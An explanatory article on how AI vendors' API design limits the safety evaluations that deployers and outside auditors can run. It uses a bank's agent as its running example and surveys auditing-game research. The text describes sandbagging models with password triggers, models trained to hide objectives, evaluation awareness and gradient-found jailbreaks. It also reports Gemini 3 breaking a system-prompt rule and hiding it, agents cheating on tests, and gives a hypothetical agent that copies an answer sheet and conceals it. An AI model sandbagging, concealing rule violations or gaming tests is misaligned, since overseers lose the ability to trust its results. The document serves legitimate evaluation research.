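# How AI Vendors' Tools Limit the Safety Evaluations That Customers and Outside Auditors Can Run

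## What an evaluation needs, and who controls it

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model, or a product that contains one, behaves harmfully or could do so if misused. The test may be as simple as asking a chatbot for bomb-making instructions and reading the reply, or it may run for weeks and involve retraining the model. A company that develops a model can test it in almost any way it likes because it has the model itself. Its customers reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text and receive text back, or they buy a finished product that contains the model. The vendor designs the API and decides whether the model's reasoning is returned along with the answer, whether last month's version still runs, and whether anyone can save a full record of what happened. Those decisions determine which safety evaluations a customer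 or an outside auditor can run, and they affect how much anyone should trust the results.

### From a customer's message to a stored record

A bank might want to know whether its customer-service agent ever sends personal data to outsiders. An agent is a model that software connects to tools so that it can take actions as well as write. The bank's agent can look up accounts and send email.

As many as four companies may help produce a single reply. The provider, or vendor, develops or serves the model; OpenAI and Anthropic are providers. A cloud host such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs the provider's model in its own data centres and rents out access. An agent platform supplies the software around the model, which assembles the prompt, carries out the actions the model requests and feeds back the results. The company that sells the platform is also a vendor, and is sometimes the model's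 provider. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses all this in its own work. External evaluators, who independently test models or providers' safety practices, and regulators, who can demand evidence, are outside this chain.

A customer types a question on the bank's website, which the bank controls. The platform adds a system prompt, the agent's standing instructions, written partly by the bank and partly by the platform. The request goes to the cloud host, where filters maintained by the host or the provider may block it before it reaches the model. The model writes its reasoning, then an answer or a request to use a tool, and more filters may check that output. If the output is a request for an email, the platform passes it to the bank's mail server. Each stage can leave a record, and whoever runs the stage decides whether to keep it.

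No party in the chain from model provider to customer sees all of it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents and finds that nearly all of them run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. One product, HubSpot's Breeze, lets a business build agents by filling in templates, while HubSpot's software picks the model, which is always one of OpenAI's. HubSpot cannot foresee everything its customers will use the agents for, and those customers have no way to inspect the model. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a set-up in which the model provider logs each call to the model and the account behind it, but does not see the agent's tools or what the agent does in the outside world. If a bank's agent asked to email a customer's address to a stranger, the provider could have the text of that request without knowing whether the email was sent, though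 the bank would know.

Three parties can share control of the log of a model's use on a cloud host. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, a documentation page for the Bedrock model service, a customer can save every prompt and response to storage in its own account, with the time, the model's identifier and the caller's identity. This logging is off until the customer turns it on, and it covers only one of the endpoints (the addresses software uses to reach the models).

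AWS offers a zero data retention option, described in its *Data retention*, under which it stores neither inputs nor outputs. But some providers require customers to accept human review before using their models. To use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or 5.1, a customer must let AWS keep its prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and review them; Anthropic does not receive them. A customer on zero retention gets an error message instead, and Anthropic manages the exemptions. The bank could confine this review to a single project, but only on an endpoint that the prompt-saving feature does not cover. To confine the review and still save prompts, it would need either a separate AWS account for the agent or its own logging software.

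### How far into the model a tester can see

Black-box access lets a tester only send inputs and read outputs. That is enough for the bank's staff to pose as a customer's former husband, ask for her new address a few hundred times in different words, and count how often the system reveals it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for any informative audit, because the answers come from the actual system and show how it would behave in practice.

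Grey-box access adds some internal signals, often log probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability; the log probability is the logarithm of that probability. If the model gives a probability of 0.002 to the token that would begin the customer's address, a black-box tester would see that token about once in 500 tries, while a grey-box tester can read its natural logarithm, −6.2, from a single call. For a longer phrase, the tester adds up the log probabilities of its tokens. But a model can reveal an address in many different wordings, and the tester has to guess which ones to check.

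White-box access lets a tester inspect a model's weights (the numbers set by training), activations (the values it computes on the way to an answer) and gradients (which show how small changes to the input or the weights would change the output), and also fine-tune the model, or train it further. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user's opinions. A black-box tester can only collect answers and look for a slant, while a white-box tester can train a classifier to guess from the activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can tell, the activations probably contain no information about the user's politics that the model could use to pander, which is better evidence than a set of neutral answers. A finite number of queries can prove that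 a failure exists, but without further assumptions it cannot prove that none does.

Definitions of black-, grey- and white-box access vary. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box and reserves white-box for testers who can also set the training objective. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) classes a deployer's position as grey-box because the deployer holds logs, prompts and records of tool use. By the definitions above, the bank has black-box access to the model, however good its own records are.

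A tester needs access to the model, information about it and time, which Charnock and colleagues treat separately. Information includes the system prompt, the topics in the training data, the results of the provider's own tests and the list of safeguards in operation. If a model fails to answer a dangerous question, the system prompt can show whether it lacks the ability or was instructed not to answer. The testing company Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat the ones that failed to run. Deeper access can make up for some of the missing time, since log probabilities give steadier estimates from fewer samples. Limited access is harder to make up for. For example, a backdoor, a hidden trigger inside a model, is very hard to find from outputs alone, even for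 a tester who has the whole training dataset.

### Which tests need which features

How much access an evaluator needs depends on the question. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), suggests that a system's inputs and outputs may be enough to tell whether it has discriminated unlawfully. One commenter told the agency that auditors judging what a thief could do with a stolen model need the same access the thief would have. Most of the bank's questions require a level of access between these two.

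| Evaluation | The bank's version | What the tester needs | Can the bank run it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal test | Does the agent refuse when a stranger asks for a customer's address? | Inputs and outputs; permission to send hostile prompts | Yes, if the vendor's terms allow it |
| Estimate of rare failures | How often does it leak data, if the true rate is one conversation in 100,000? | A very large number of calls, or log probabilities, or activations | Only roughly |
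| Check of reasoning | Did the model write that the recipient was an outsider before it sent the email? | Raw reasoning text: everything the model writes before its answer | Only if the vendor shows that text |
| Regression test after an update | Does the agent leak more than it did last month? | Old and new versions side by side; notice of changes to filters and settings | In part: it can repeat saved tests |
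| Review of agent actions | What did the agent send, to whom, and after which steps? | Session transcripts, with prompts, responses and tool calls | In part: it has its own mail records |
| Test for hidden abilities | Could the model compile a file on a customer if someone got past its refusals? | Fine-tuning, or a helpful-only model (a version without trained refusals) | Only if the vendor sells fine-tuning |
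| Test of safeguards | If the model tries to leak data, does a filter stop it? | Filters that the tester can switch off or test separately | Only for its own filters |

### What a missing feature does to a test

If the provider withholds raw reasoning text, the bank cannot check it at all. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), which proposes audit trails for systems made of several agents, acknowledges that its own design has this limit. A company can instrument everything it owns but cannot force a vendor's model to expose its reasoning. Staufer and colleagues used public documentation to assess 30 agents and found that ten offered detailed action traces with visible reasoning, while six gave summarised reasoning without detailed records of tool use. For twelve, they found no usage monitoring, or only a notice that the user had reached a limit.

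Other tests can still be run but need far more conversations. If a leak happens in a fraction *p* of conversations, a test of *n* independent conversations misses it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in 100,000, a bank that handles a million conversations a year will leak data about ten times a year, but a test of 1,000 conversations has a 99% chance of finding nothing. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak, the bank needs about 3/*p* conversations, or 300,000. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), typical test sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as computationally infeasible for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. A large bank might manage the 300,000 conversations needed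 to detect a one-in-100,000 leak, but it would need three billion for a one-in-a-billion leak.

There are methods that need less compute, though some depend on signals from inside the model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that keeps shifting effort towards the partial answers that look most likely to end in the failure. It identifies them from the model's internal representations, which an ordinary API does not return. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* instead measures how likely each test query is to set off the bad behaviour, then extrapolates from the worst queries in a set of 1,000 to a deployment of 100,000 queries. The forecasts can be sensitive to the choice of test queries.

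The most awkward case is a test that finishes but shows less than it appears to. Suppose that all of the bank's attempts to extract an address fail. The model may have refused, or it may have complied every time while a filter blocked the output. A black-box tester cannot study the filters separately, as Casper and colleagues note, and so may be unable to tell which happened. The difference matters once someone changes the filter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term "configuration drift" for changes of this kind around an unchanged model, such as a looser filter threshold, a new tool, or a different rule for routing requests between models. After such a change, the bank's clean result may be a false negative, meaning that it misses a danger that is present, and nothing in the result would indicate this. Repeating the test could show that behaviour had changed, but not what caused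 the change or who made it.

Scores without logs can also understate how well agents perform. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the logs of 13 models on a test in which agents serve simulated airline customers, and found that half of the 50 tasks were faulty. When they excluded those tasks, the average share of tasks that a model got right on all five tries rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The logs also revealed a weakness that the scores had hidden. Two older models, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored about the same, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to break the airline's policy when a customer persisted. That difference would be more useful than the overall scores to a bank worried about con artists.

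### What the bank can do alone, and what it must ask for

The bank can do a good deal without anyone's help. It can fill a test copy of its database with invented customers and search the outgoing mail for their details. It can hire people to play con artists, rerun the same set of tests every week, and put its own filter on the mail server and attack that. For the rest it has to ask:

- the agent platform, for complete session transcripts that it can export, including the sessions in which no email went out;
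- the cloud host, for logs that cover the endpoint its agent uses, and for usage limits high enough for large tests;
- the provider, for a fixed model version that stays available, notice of changes to filters and routing, log probabilities, raw reasoning text, and the filters' verdict on each message.

A helpful-only model is harder to obtain, and a provider is more likely to grant access to an external evaluator than to a bank. NTIA lists reasons for vendors to refuse access, which could expose trade secrets, safeguards against misuse, and people's private data. It also mentions a partial remedy, an interface that controls what the outsider can do, which other writers call structured access.

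Evidence is divided in the same way after an accident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical case similar to the bank's, in which a financial firm's assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product and then triggers an unauthorised transaction. The firm can compare its logs and prompts and replay the parts it controls. Only the provider can check whether someone poisoned the data used to fine-tune the model. A regulator who has only the harmful outputs must infer the cause from them, with much less confidence.

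Deployers also skip tests that they could run. Kirgis and colleagues argue that few people analyse agents' logs because good analysis takes time and money and skipping it has too few consequences. A bank that never turns on prompt logging at AWS will have no saved prompts to read, through no fault of the provider. The vendor also cannot do all of the work for the bank, because the bank knows best which failures matter in its business and how many it can tolerate. An evaluation may therefore be missing because the deployer lacked the skill, budget or desire to run it, even where the interface allowed it.

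## Auditing experiments that varied the testers' access

In an auditing game, researchers plant a fault in a model and give testers different tools to measure how much access helps them find it. The organisers know the right answer, which they would not in an audit of a commercial model, so they can count both the faults that testers miss and the harmless models they wrongly flag. The evidence for deeper access from the games and tool comparisons of 2025 and 2026 is more mixed than its advocates had led people to expect.

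### The argument from 2024

Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access in January 2024. As far as they knew, outside audits of proprietary models had until then relied on black-box access and a little documentation. Much of their argument is that deeper access makes failures easier to find. A black-box tester has to guess which inputs might make a model misbehave, while a tester with gradients can calculate which changes to an input push it that way. People found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running such a calculation on an open model and then trying the result on the closed ones. These attacks often look like gibberish, so a tester writing prompts by hand would be very unlikely to think of them.

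Fine-tuning gives a tester another way to search, since a small number of new training examples can undo almost all of a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows an auditor's test questions can fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) add that the same model can behave differently in each product that contains it, and they expect inspecting its internals to reveal harmful abilities whatever the product.

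Casper and colleagues conceded that people writing prompts by hand had produced some of the best attacks on language models, and that methods for reading a model's internals were imperfect. Their paper surveys techniques but does not measure how often an auditor with one kind of access succeeds where an auditor with another kind fails.

### A concealed aim and four teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective based on reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring to earn high scores in training), then trained it to conceal that objective. Four teams of human auditors investigated the model without knowing what the objective was. Three of them found it, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues in *AuditBench* (2026). Goyal, Cen and Ho report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026)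 that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team with only API access did not.

That result fits the 2024 argument, but it is weak evidence because only one team worked through an API. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail anyway, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the API team. The comparison also can't separate the effect of having the weights from the effect of having the training data, and an auditor who can search the training data may not need to interpret any activations. A customer of a closed commercial model has neither the weights nor the training data.

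An auditing game can't be repeated with the same people, because they know the answer afterwards, so researchers began to use AI agents as auditors. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model in parallel. The agent uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours. An API customer can also hold such conversations, within the vendor's terms and usage limits.

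### Models that underperform on purpose

Some faults, such as sandbagging, are much harder to expose by talking to a model. A model sandbags when it hides its abilities during a test. A developer who trusts the result could release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with partners. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of the same size had to identify which were sandbagging.

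The red team had trained two of the models to imitate a much weaker model unless the input contained a "password", which let the organisers confirm that the models still had the abilities they were hiding. One, called Cedar, underperformed at many tasks. The other, Oak, underperformed only at hacking challenges, and its password was a list of tools indented by two spaces instead of the usual four. The harmless models had features that might look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and Yew was a small model that the red team had made look larger by adding layers that did nothing.

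The blue team had the models' weights throughout. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and train small classifiers, called probes, to detect signs of deception in the models' activations. The second phase allowed fine-tuning and added 80 person-hours.

| Model | What it really was | Blue team's estimate that it was sandbagging, phase one | Phase two, with fine-tuning |
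|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging at many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging at hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Random guessing would have averaged two and a half. In the first phase, the team accused all three harmless models of sandbagging and wrote that Cedar, which was a sandbagger, was "the only model that should be deployed". Its verdict on Yew is the oddest, because Yew was a copy of the small, trusted model the team already had for comparison. The auditors expected a model of Yew's apparent size to be more capable, so they mistook ordinary weakness for sandbagging. The team's percentages probably overstate how sure it was, since the rules required at least 90% for a model it called a sandbagger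 and at most 50% for one it called harmless.

Black-box methods did worst. Cedar's transcripts contained nothing suspicious, and changing the prompt often raised harmless models' scores at least as much as Cedar's. Probes did better, giving Cedar high deception scores on many tests. The team therefore had the right evidence in the first phase but did not trust it enough to act on it. The probes also reacted to double negatives in Baobab and Oak, and they missed Oak's sandbagging.

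Fine-tuning worked even better. The team trained models on a single correct answer written by a stronger model, and Cedar's scores rose sharply. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking challenges, but a later check showed that it would have raised Oak's score on them by about 35 percentage points. However, training on one example also raised the score of Baobab, which was not holding back, by ten points on a set of hard science questions, so a jump in score does not prove that a model was holding back. An evaluator who only wants to measure how able a model is can ignore that problem and fine-tune the model before testing it. For that purpose, a vendor's fine-tuning service might be more useful to an outside tester than access to the model's activations.

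One rule of the game favoured white-box methods by letting the red team train its models to defeat the black-box monitoring it expected, but not to defeat detectors that use activations. The models had also learned to sandbag without writing out a plan, so the blue team could not catch them by reading their reasoning, as it might catch a real model that had to think about when to underperform. Taylor and colleagues say that one blue team and ten models, five of them from an easier trial game, are too few to give reliable detection rates.

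Auditors do far better when nobody has disguised the fault. In the trial game, the blue team caught one of the two simpler sandbagging models, grew moderately suspicious of the other and accused no harmless model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own auditing process on models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide it. One person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and cleared both harmless models.

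### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

Sheshadri and colleagues used a much larger sample. They planted 14 behaviours in the open model Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They made four versions of the model for each behaviour, training two on documents that described it and two on example conversations. Within each pair, one version received stronger training against confessing. An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

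With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, a black-box one, raised that to 58.0%. It gives the model plain text to continue, without the usual formatting that marks who is speaking, while a second model supplies varied openings. The next best, at 53.2%, makes the model write the user's side of the conversation, a technique that Marks and colleagues introduced. The third, at 51.6%, forces the model to begin its answer with chosen words. All three depended on the second model. When the agent had to think of the openings itself, it did no better than with chat alone, and in two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it.

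None of the white-box tools did as well. One, which adjusts the model's activations to make it more honest, cut the success rate to 22.3%. Models adjusted this way often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on those.

Deeper access helped with some models. Where a model had learned its behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, white-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. One model in this group had a bias against AI regulation. The agent found the bias in one run out of 16 with chat alone and in 14 with a tool that describes activations in words, though it found the bias in 15 with each of two black-box tools. With the models that had stronger training against confession, white-box tools lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points. In the hardest group, no tool of either kind added more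 than 2.1 points.

The agent sometimes failed to use the internal evidence it had. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into recognisable concepts, revealed concepts related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor might have followed this clue, and Sheshadri and colleagues think that better agents may depend less on how their tools are packaged.

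The three best-performing tools count as black-box because they handle only text, but customers can't use any of them through an ordinary chat window. The vendor decides whether its API will continue plain text, write the user's turn, or accept the first words of an answer. In this experiment, those features helped a second model more than access to the activations did.

A later result on the same models gives more support to the case for deeper access. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a small trained component that makes a model report the behaviours it has learned. An agent with this tool succeeded in 59% of runs, against 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best white-box tool. However, 59% is only about one percentage point above the 58.0% that Sheshadri and colleagues measured for text completion. Fitting the component also requires the cooperation of whoever holds the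 model's weights.

### Asking the model, or looking inside it

A white-box tool can seem useful when asking the model the right question would have revealed the same information. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to rule this out. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a particular car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned no explanation, and some learned to confidently explain a different rule. An auditing agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

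When the explanations were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were false or missing, gradient-based tools improved the agent's accuracy by three to five percentage points, and the other white-box tools gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues suggest that gradients track which facts drive the decision, while the other tools mostly detect which facts appear in the model's input. The rules were simple and the models small, so tools that failed here are unlikely to do better on a commercial model with a subtler fault.

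The value of access also depends on what the auditor wants to know. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors for three auditing tasks, varying each detector's size, number of queries and depth of access to the model. The first task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller detectors, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap depends on the model's outputs, so a regulator checking for unequal treatment may benefit more from extra queries than from access to activations.

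In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers could not detect this, however many queries it made. Detection improved when the auditor also saw the number behind each answer, which is comparable to a log probability, and improved again when it saw the model's internal layers. The experiment used small classifiers, but any auditor working through a vendor's API also has to assume that each reply is the model's response to the question asked.

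The third task was to detect lies told by four large language models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a detector with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the models' internal layers scored 0.90. With one layer and 100 transcripts it scored 0.92, and with one layer and 3,000 transcripts it scored 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. These scores may overstate the benefit of internal access, because the detector represented each reply's text as a compressed count of its words. A person or a language model reading the actual text might have caught more lies.

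The detectors also learned from only one kind of lie, the kind a model is instructed to tell. With full access and all the data, they averaged 0.99 on that kind and 0.67 on others. The detectors for two of the models did no better than guessing on one of these others, in which a model under pressure picks a different answer from its usual one. These results count against Tlaie and Farrell's hope that a model's internals will reveal the same thing in every setting.

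It also exposes a weakness in the evidence for white-box tools, because nearly all of that evidence comes from models with deliberately planted faults. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that such narrow training leaves unusually readable traces, so a fault that arose by accident in ordinary training could be harder to see. The same doubt applies to the black-box tools, which did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents. Having such a model continue a plain text is a natural way to get it to reproduce what it learned from them.

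### Models that recognise a test

Models can often tell a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness, and some behave better when they do. The strongest recent argument for deeper access is that black-box testing may be unable to correct for this. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, argues that a deceptive model with this ability could look harmless in every test and act differently once released. More tests of the same kind would not expose such a model.

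Apollo supports this with an experiment it ran with OpenAI on the model o3. When the researchers deleted remarks about being tested from the model's reasoning, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Testers with ordinary API access cannot edit a model's reasoning in this way.

Reading the reasoning may not be enough either. In tests of its model Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the model voiced a suspicion of being tested 0.8% of the time, while signs of one appeared in its activations 6.5% of the time. With another tool, which translates activations into English, Anthropic found such signs in 16% of cases where a model had voiced no suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that on real conversations, from users who had agreed to let the company train on their data, the tool indicated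 awareness of a test less than 1% of the time. That rate should have been higher if the tool tended to indicate suspicion regardless of the conversation.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model said too often that it was being tested. The paper also cites a warning that probes of a model's internals meant to detect evaluation awareness may be responding to the format of the prompt instead.

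Apollo tells evaluators to assume that models are always aware of being tested and that this awareness always affects black-box results, which goes further than this evidence supports. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which changing a model's internal sense of being tested shifted its behaviour, but the size and direction of the shift varied between models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested whether models exploit loopholes in their tasks and found that remarks about being tested were extremely rare, though a count of remarks gives only a lower bound on awareness.

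The disagreement is a reason for deeper access. If the effect differs between models, an evaluator has to measure it on the model being tested, most directly by changing the model's reasoning or activations and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Apollo asks for the means to do this: the raw reasoning text, activations, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and any control the developer uses to suppress awareness of tests. It also wants outside evaluators to get the same kinds of access as the developer's own testers, unless the developer can show that they do not need it. Apollo tests models for the leading laboratories and would benefit from such a rule, but the o3 experiment shows that at least some of this access can change an evaluation's result.

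Testers without that access can still make their tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK institute took summaries of tasks from real use and ran them in its test environment. This helps show whether a model recognises a test from the task or from its surroundings. The institute then looked for remarks about testing in the models' reasoning and outputs, and separately asked the models to tell test records from real ones. A bank could also run summaries of real tasks in its tests, because it has a large stock of its own customers' requests, which most outside evaluators lack.

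## Hidden reasoning text

Raw reasoning text should be the easiest item on Apollo's list for a provider to supply. A reasoning model writes it in more or less ordinary language before answering, and the provider's servers already hold it, whereas activations and gradients take special software to extract and interpret. Some customers could once read all of the reasoning text, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now offer ordinary customers at most a summary, plus an encrypted copy they can't open.

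### From full text to empty fields

OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024. It had trained the model to write at length before answering, notice its mistakes and try another approach when one failed. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) includes several chains of thought from the preview version and reports the decision to show users only a summary. Developers who used o1 through the API got no reasoning, and the programmer Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, found it frustrating that OpenAI still billed them for it. To make up for some of the loss, OpenAI taught the model to repeat useful ideas from its reasoning in its answers. That helps a user with a maths problem, but a tester looking for deception needs to see the ideas that a deceptive model would leave out of its answer.

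By contrast, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, returned its reasoning in full. Three months later, with Claude 4, Anthropic began using a smaller model to condense long reasoning, which it expected to need only about 5% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, a guide from that period, customers who needed the full text "in rare cases" could ask the sales team. AWS's *Extended thinking* directed AWS customers to their account team.

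Anthropic's later models show less of their reasoning. Up to Claude Opus 4.6, the first few lines of a reasoning summary were more detailed than the rest. Claude Mythos Preview condenses its reasoning from the first word, and models from Opus 4.7 onwards return no readable reasoning by default.

Developers using Gemini also lost access to the detailed reasoning when Google hid it in AI Studio, its web tool for trying out Gemini models. A complaint titled *Massive Regression* on Google's developer forum drew more than 100 comments. One contributor reported many ways to trick Gemini into revealing the raw text, so hiding it may have been better at stopping honest testers than determined ones.

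### What customers receive now

The table is based on three current guides: OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, in a version written for GPT-5.5, Anthropic's *Thinking* and Google's *Gemini thinking*.

| Provider | What the API returns by default | What a customer can request | Who gets more |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No reasoning text, only a count of the tokens the model used for reasoning | A summary, on models that support one, sometimes only after OpenAI has verified the customer's organisation; an encrypted copy | Selected outside evaluators, under contract |
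| Anthropic | On current models, an encrypted copy and an empty text field | A summary, written by a different model | The guide offers no route to the raw text |
| Google | An encrypted signature | A summary, which may be empty | Not stated |

The encrypted copy lets a model continue from its earlier reasoning when the customer sends the conversation back. If the bank's agent leaked an address, the bank could have an encrypted record that it couldn't read of what the model wrote beforehand. Anthropic decrypts these records on its servers whenever a conversation continues, but its guide doesn't describe any way for a customer to have one decrypted for it to read. Records from Anthropic's newest models also work only in the account that produced them or a linked one, so the bank couldn't give them to an auditor to use in a separate account.

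Anthropic's rules also prevent a useful experiment in which a tester keeps the model's reasoning fixed and changes one earlier fact, such as whether the recipient of an email works for the bank. On recent Claude models, changing an earlier message or the system prompt invalidates all the reasoning that follows, and the API may reject the request. The tester then has to generate new reasoning, which may differ for reasons unrelated to the changed fact. Asking the model to write out its internal reasoning in its answer may not work either, because several Claude models may refuse.

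Summaries are a poor substitute for the full reasoning in long-running tests because they depend on a second model that the customer doesn't control. AWS warned customers that the instructions for Claude's summariser could change. If a bank counted suspicious remarks in its agent's summaries every month and the number fell, the agent might have improved, or the summariser might have started leaving them out.

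APIs sometimes return no reasoning summary. In the OpenAI forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a user reported a single response from o3 in August 2025 with 12 empty summaries. Another developer, in *Missing Gemini thought summaries*, found that one way of calling Gemini 3 Pro had stopped returning summaries while another still did. Software that searches summaries for signs of trouble therefore has to count an empty summary as missing data, or it will report no problems in reasoning that nobody has seen.

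### What testers use the text for

The first use of reasoning text is to tell a refusal from a lack of ability. Suppose a model gives up on a hacking challenge after three attempts. Its reasoning might show that it had looked for a flaw and run out of ideas, or that it had judged the task harmful and decided to stop trying. The answer could be the same in both cases, but only running out of ideas is evidence that the model can't do the task. Charnock and colleagues say a main reason for evaluators to have the text is that it helps them separate refusals and apparent underperformance from the real limit of a model's ability.

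Raw text can also expose deception that the answer conceals. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent built from an official Kaggle and Google tutorial. When a tool returned something unexpected, Gemini 3 broke an explicit rule in its system prompt, although nobody was attacking it. Its reasoning mentioned the rule and noted that it could comply safely by declining. It then discussed how to hide the violation, and its answer to the user did so. The testers may have seen only a summary of this reasoning, since that is all Google's interface officially returns. If so, a summary is sometimes enough to reveal deception, but a tester who finds none in a summary can't know what the summariser left out.

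The Gemini 3 agent's reasoning also covered what evaluators would be able to observe. Evaluators need to know about such reasoning because a model's remarks about being tested can affect how it behaves, as Apollo's experiment with o3 showed.

The fourth use is to measure how well anyone could supervise the model by reading its reasoning. Researchers give an agent tasks where they can independently check whether it cheated. A second model, the monitor, reads the agent's reasoning and flags suspected cheating, and the researchers count how many of the real cases it catches. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers did this while training a frontier reasoning model on programming tasks, with the older GPT-4o as the monitor. GPT-4o was much better at catching cheating when it could read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. The agent had often plainly written out its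 plan to get around the task.

A customer can run the same experiment on summaries, but the result will reflect both the model and its summariser. A poor score might mean that the model doesn't write down its plans, or that the summariser drops them. The first problem would also weaken the provider's own monitoring, while the provider could fix the second by changing the summariser.

### A right answer reached the wrong way

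Suppose the bank tests an agent by asking how much the bank owes a customer for overdraft fees charged in error. The right answer is £84, for four fees of £21. The tester has mistakenly left a sheet of expected answers in a folder the agent can open. The agent copies the figure from the sheet, then reports that the bank owes £84 and lists the four fees.

A tester who sees only the answer would mark it correct and might conclude that the agent can calculate refunds. The tester could check this without seeing the reasoning, by removing the sheet and trying again with new customers. But that test would not show whether the agent had known it was cheating.

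A summary might read, "I reviewed the files in the customer's folder and confirmed the refund." That would be true both of the agent that copied the figure and of one that added up the fees. The tester learns that the agent looked at some files and so has a reason to ask which ones. If the summary doesn't mention the answer sheet, the tester can't tell whether the agent's reasoning never mentioned it or the summariser left it out as a minor detail.

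Suppose the raw text reads, "This looks like the marking sheet. I shouldn't use it, but I'll report 84 and list the fees as if I'd added them up." The tester would have direct evidence that the agent took a shortcut, recognised that it was improper and planned to conceal it. If the text instead reads, "The refunds team has left a reference sheet that gives 84, so I'll use that," the bank should remove the sheet from the folders the agent can open, but it has much less reason to distrust the agent. A record of the files the agent opened would reveal the copying in both cases, but the tester couldn't use it to tell them apart.

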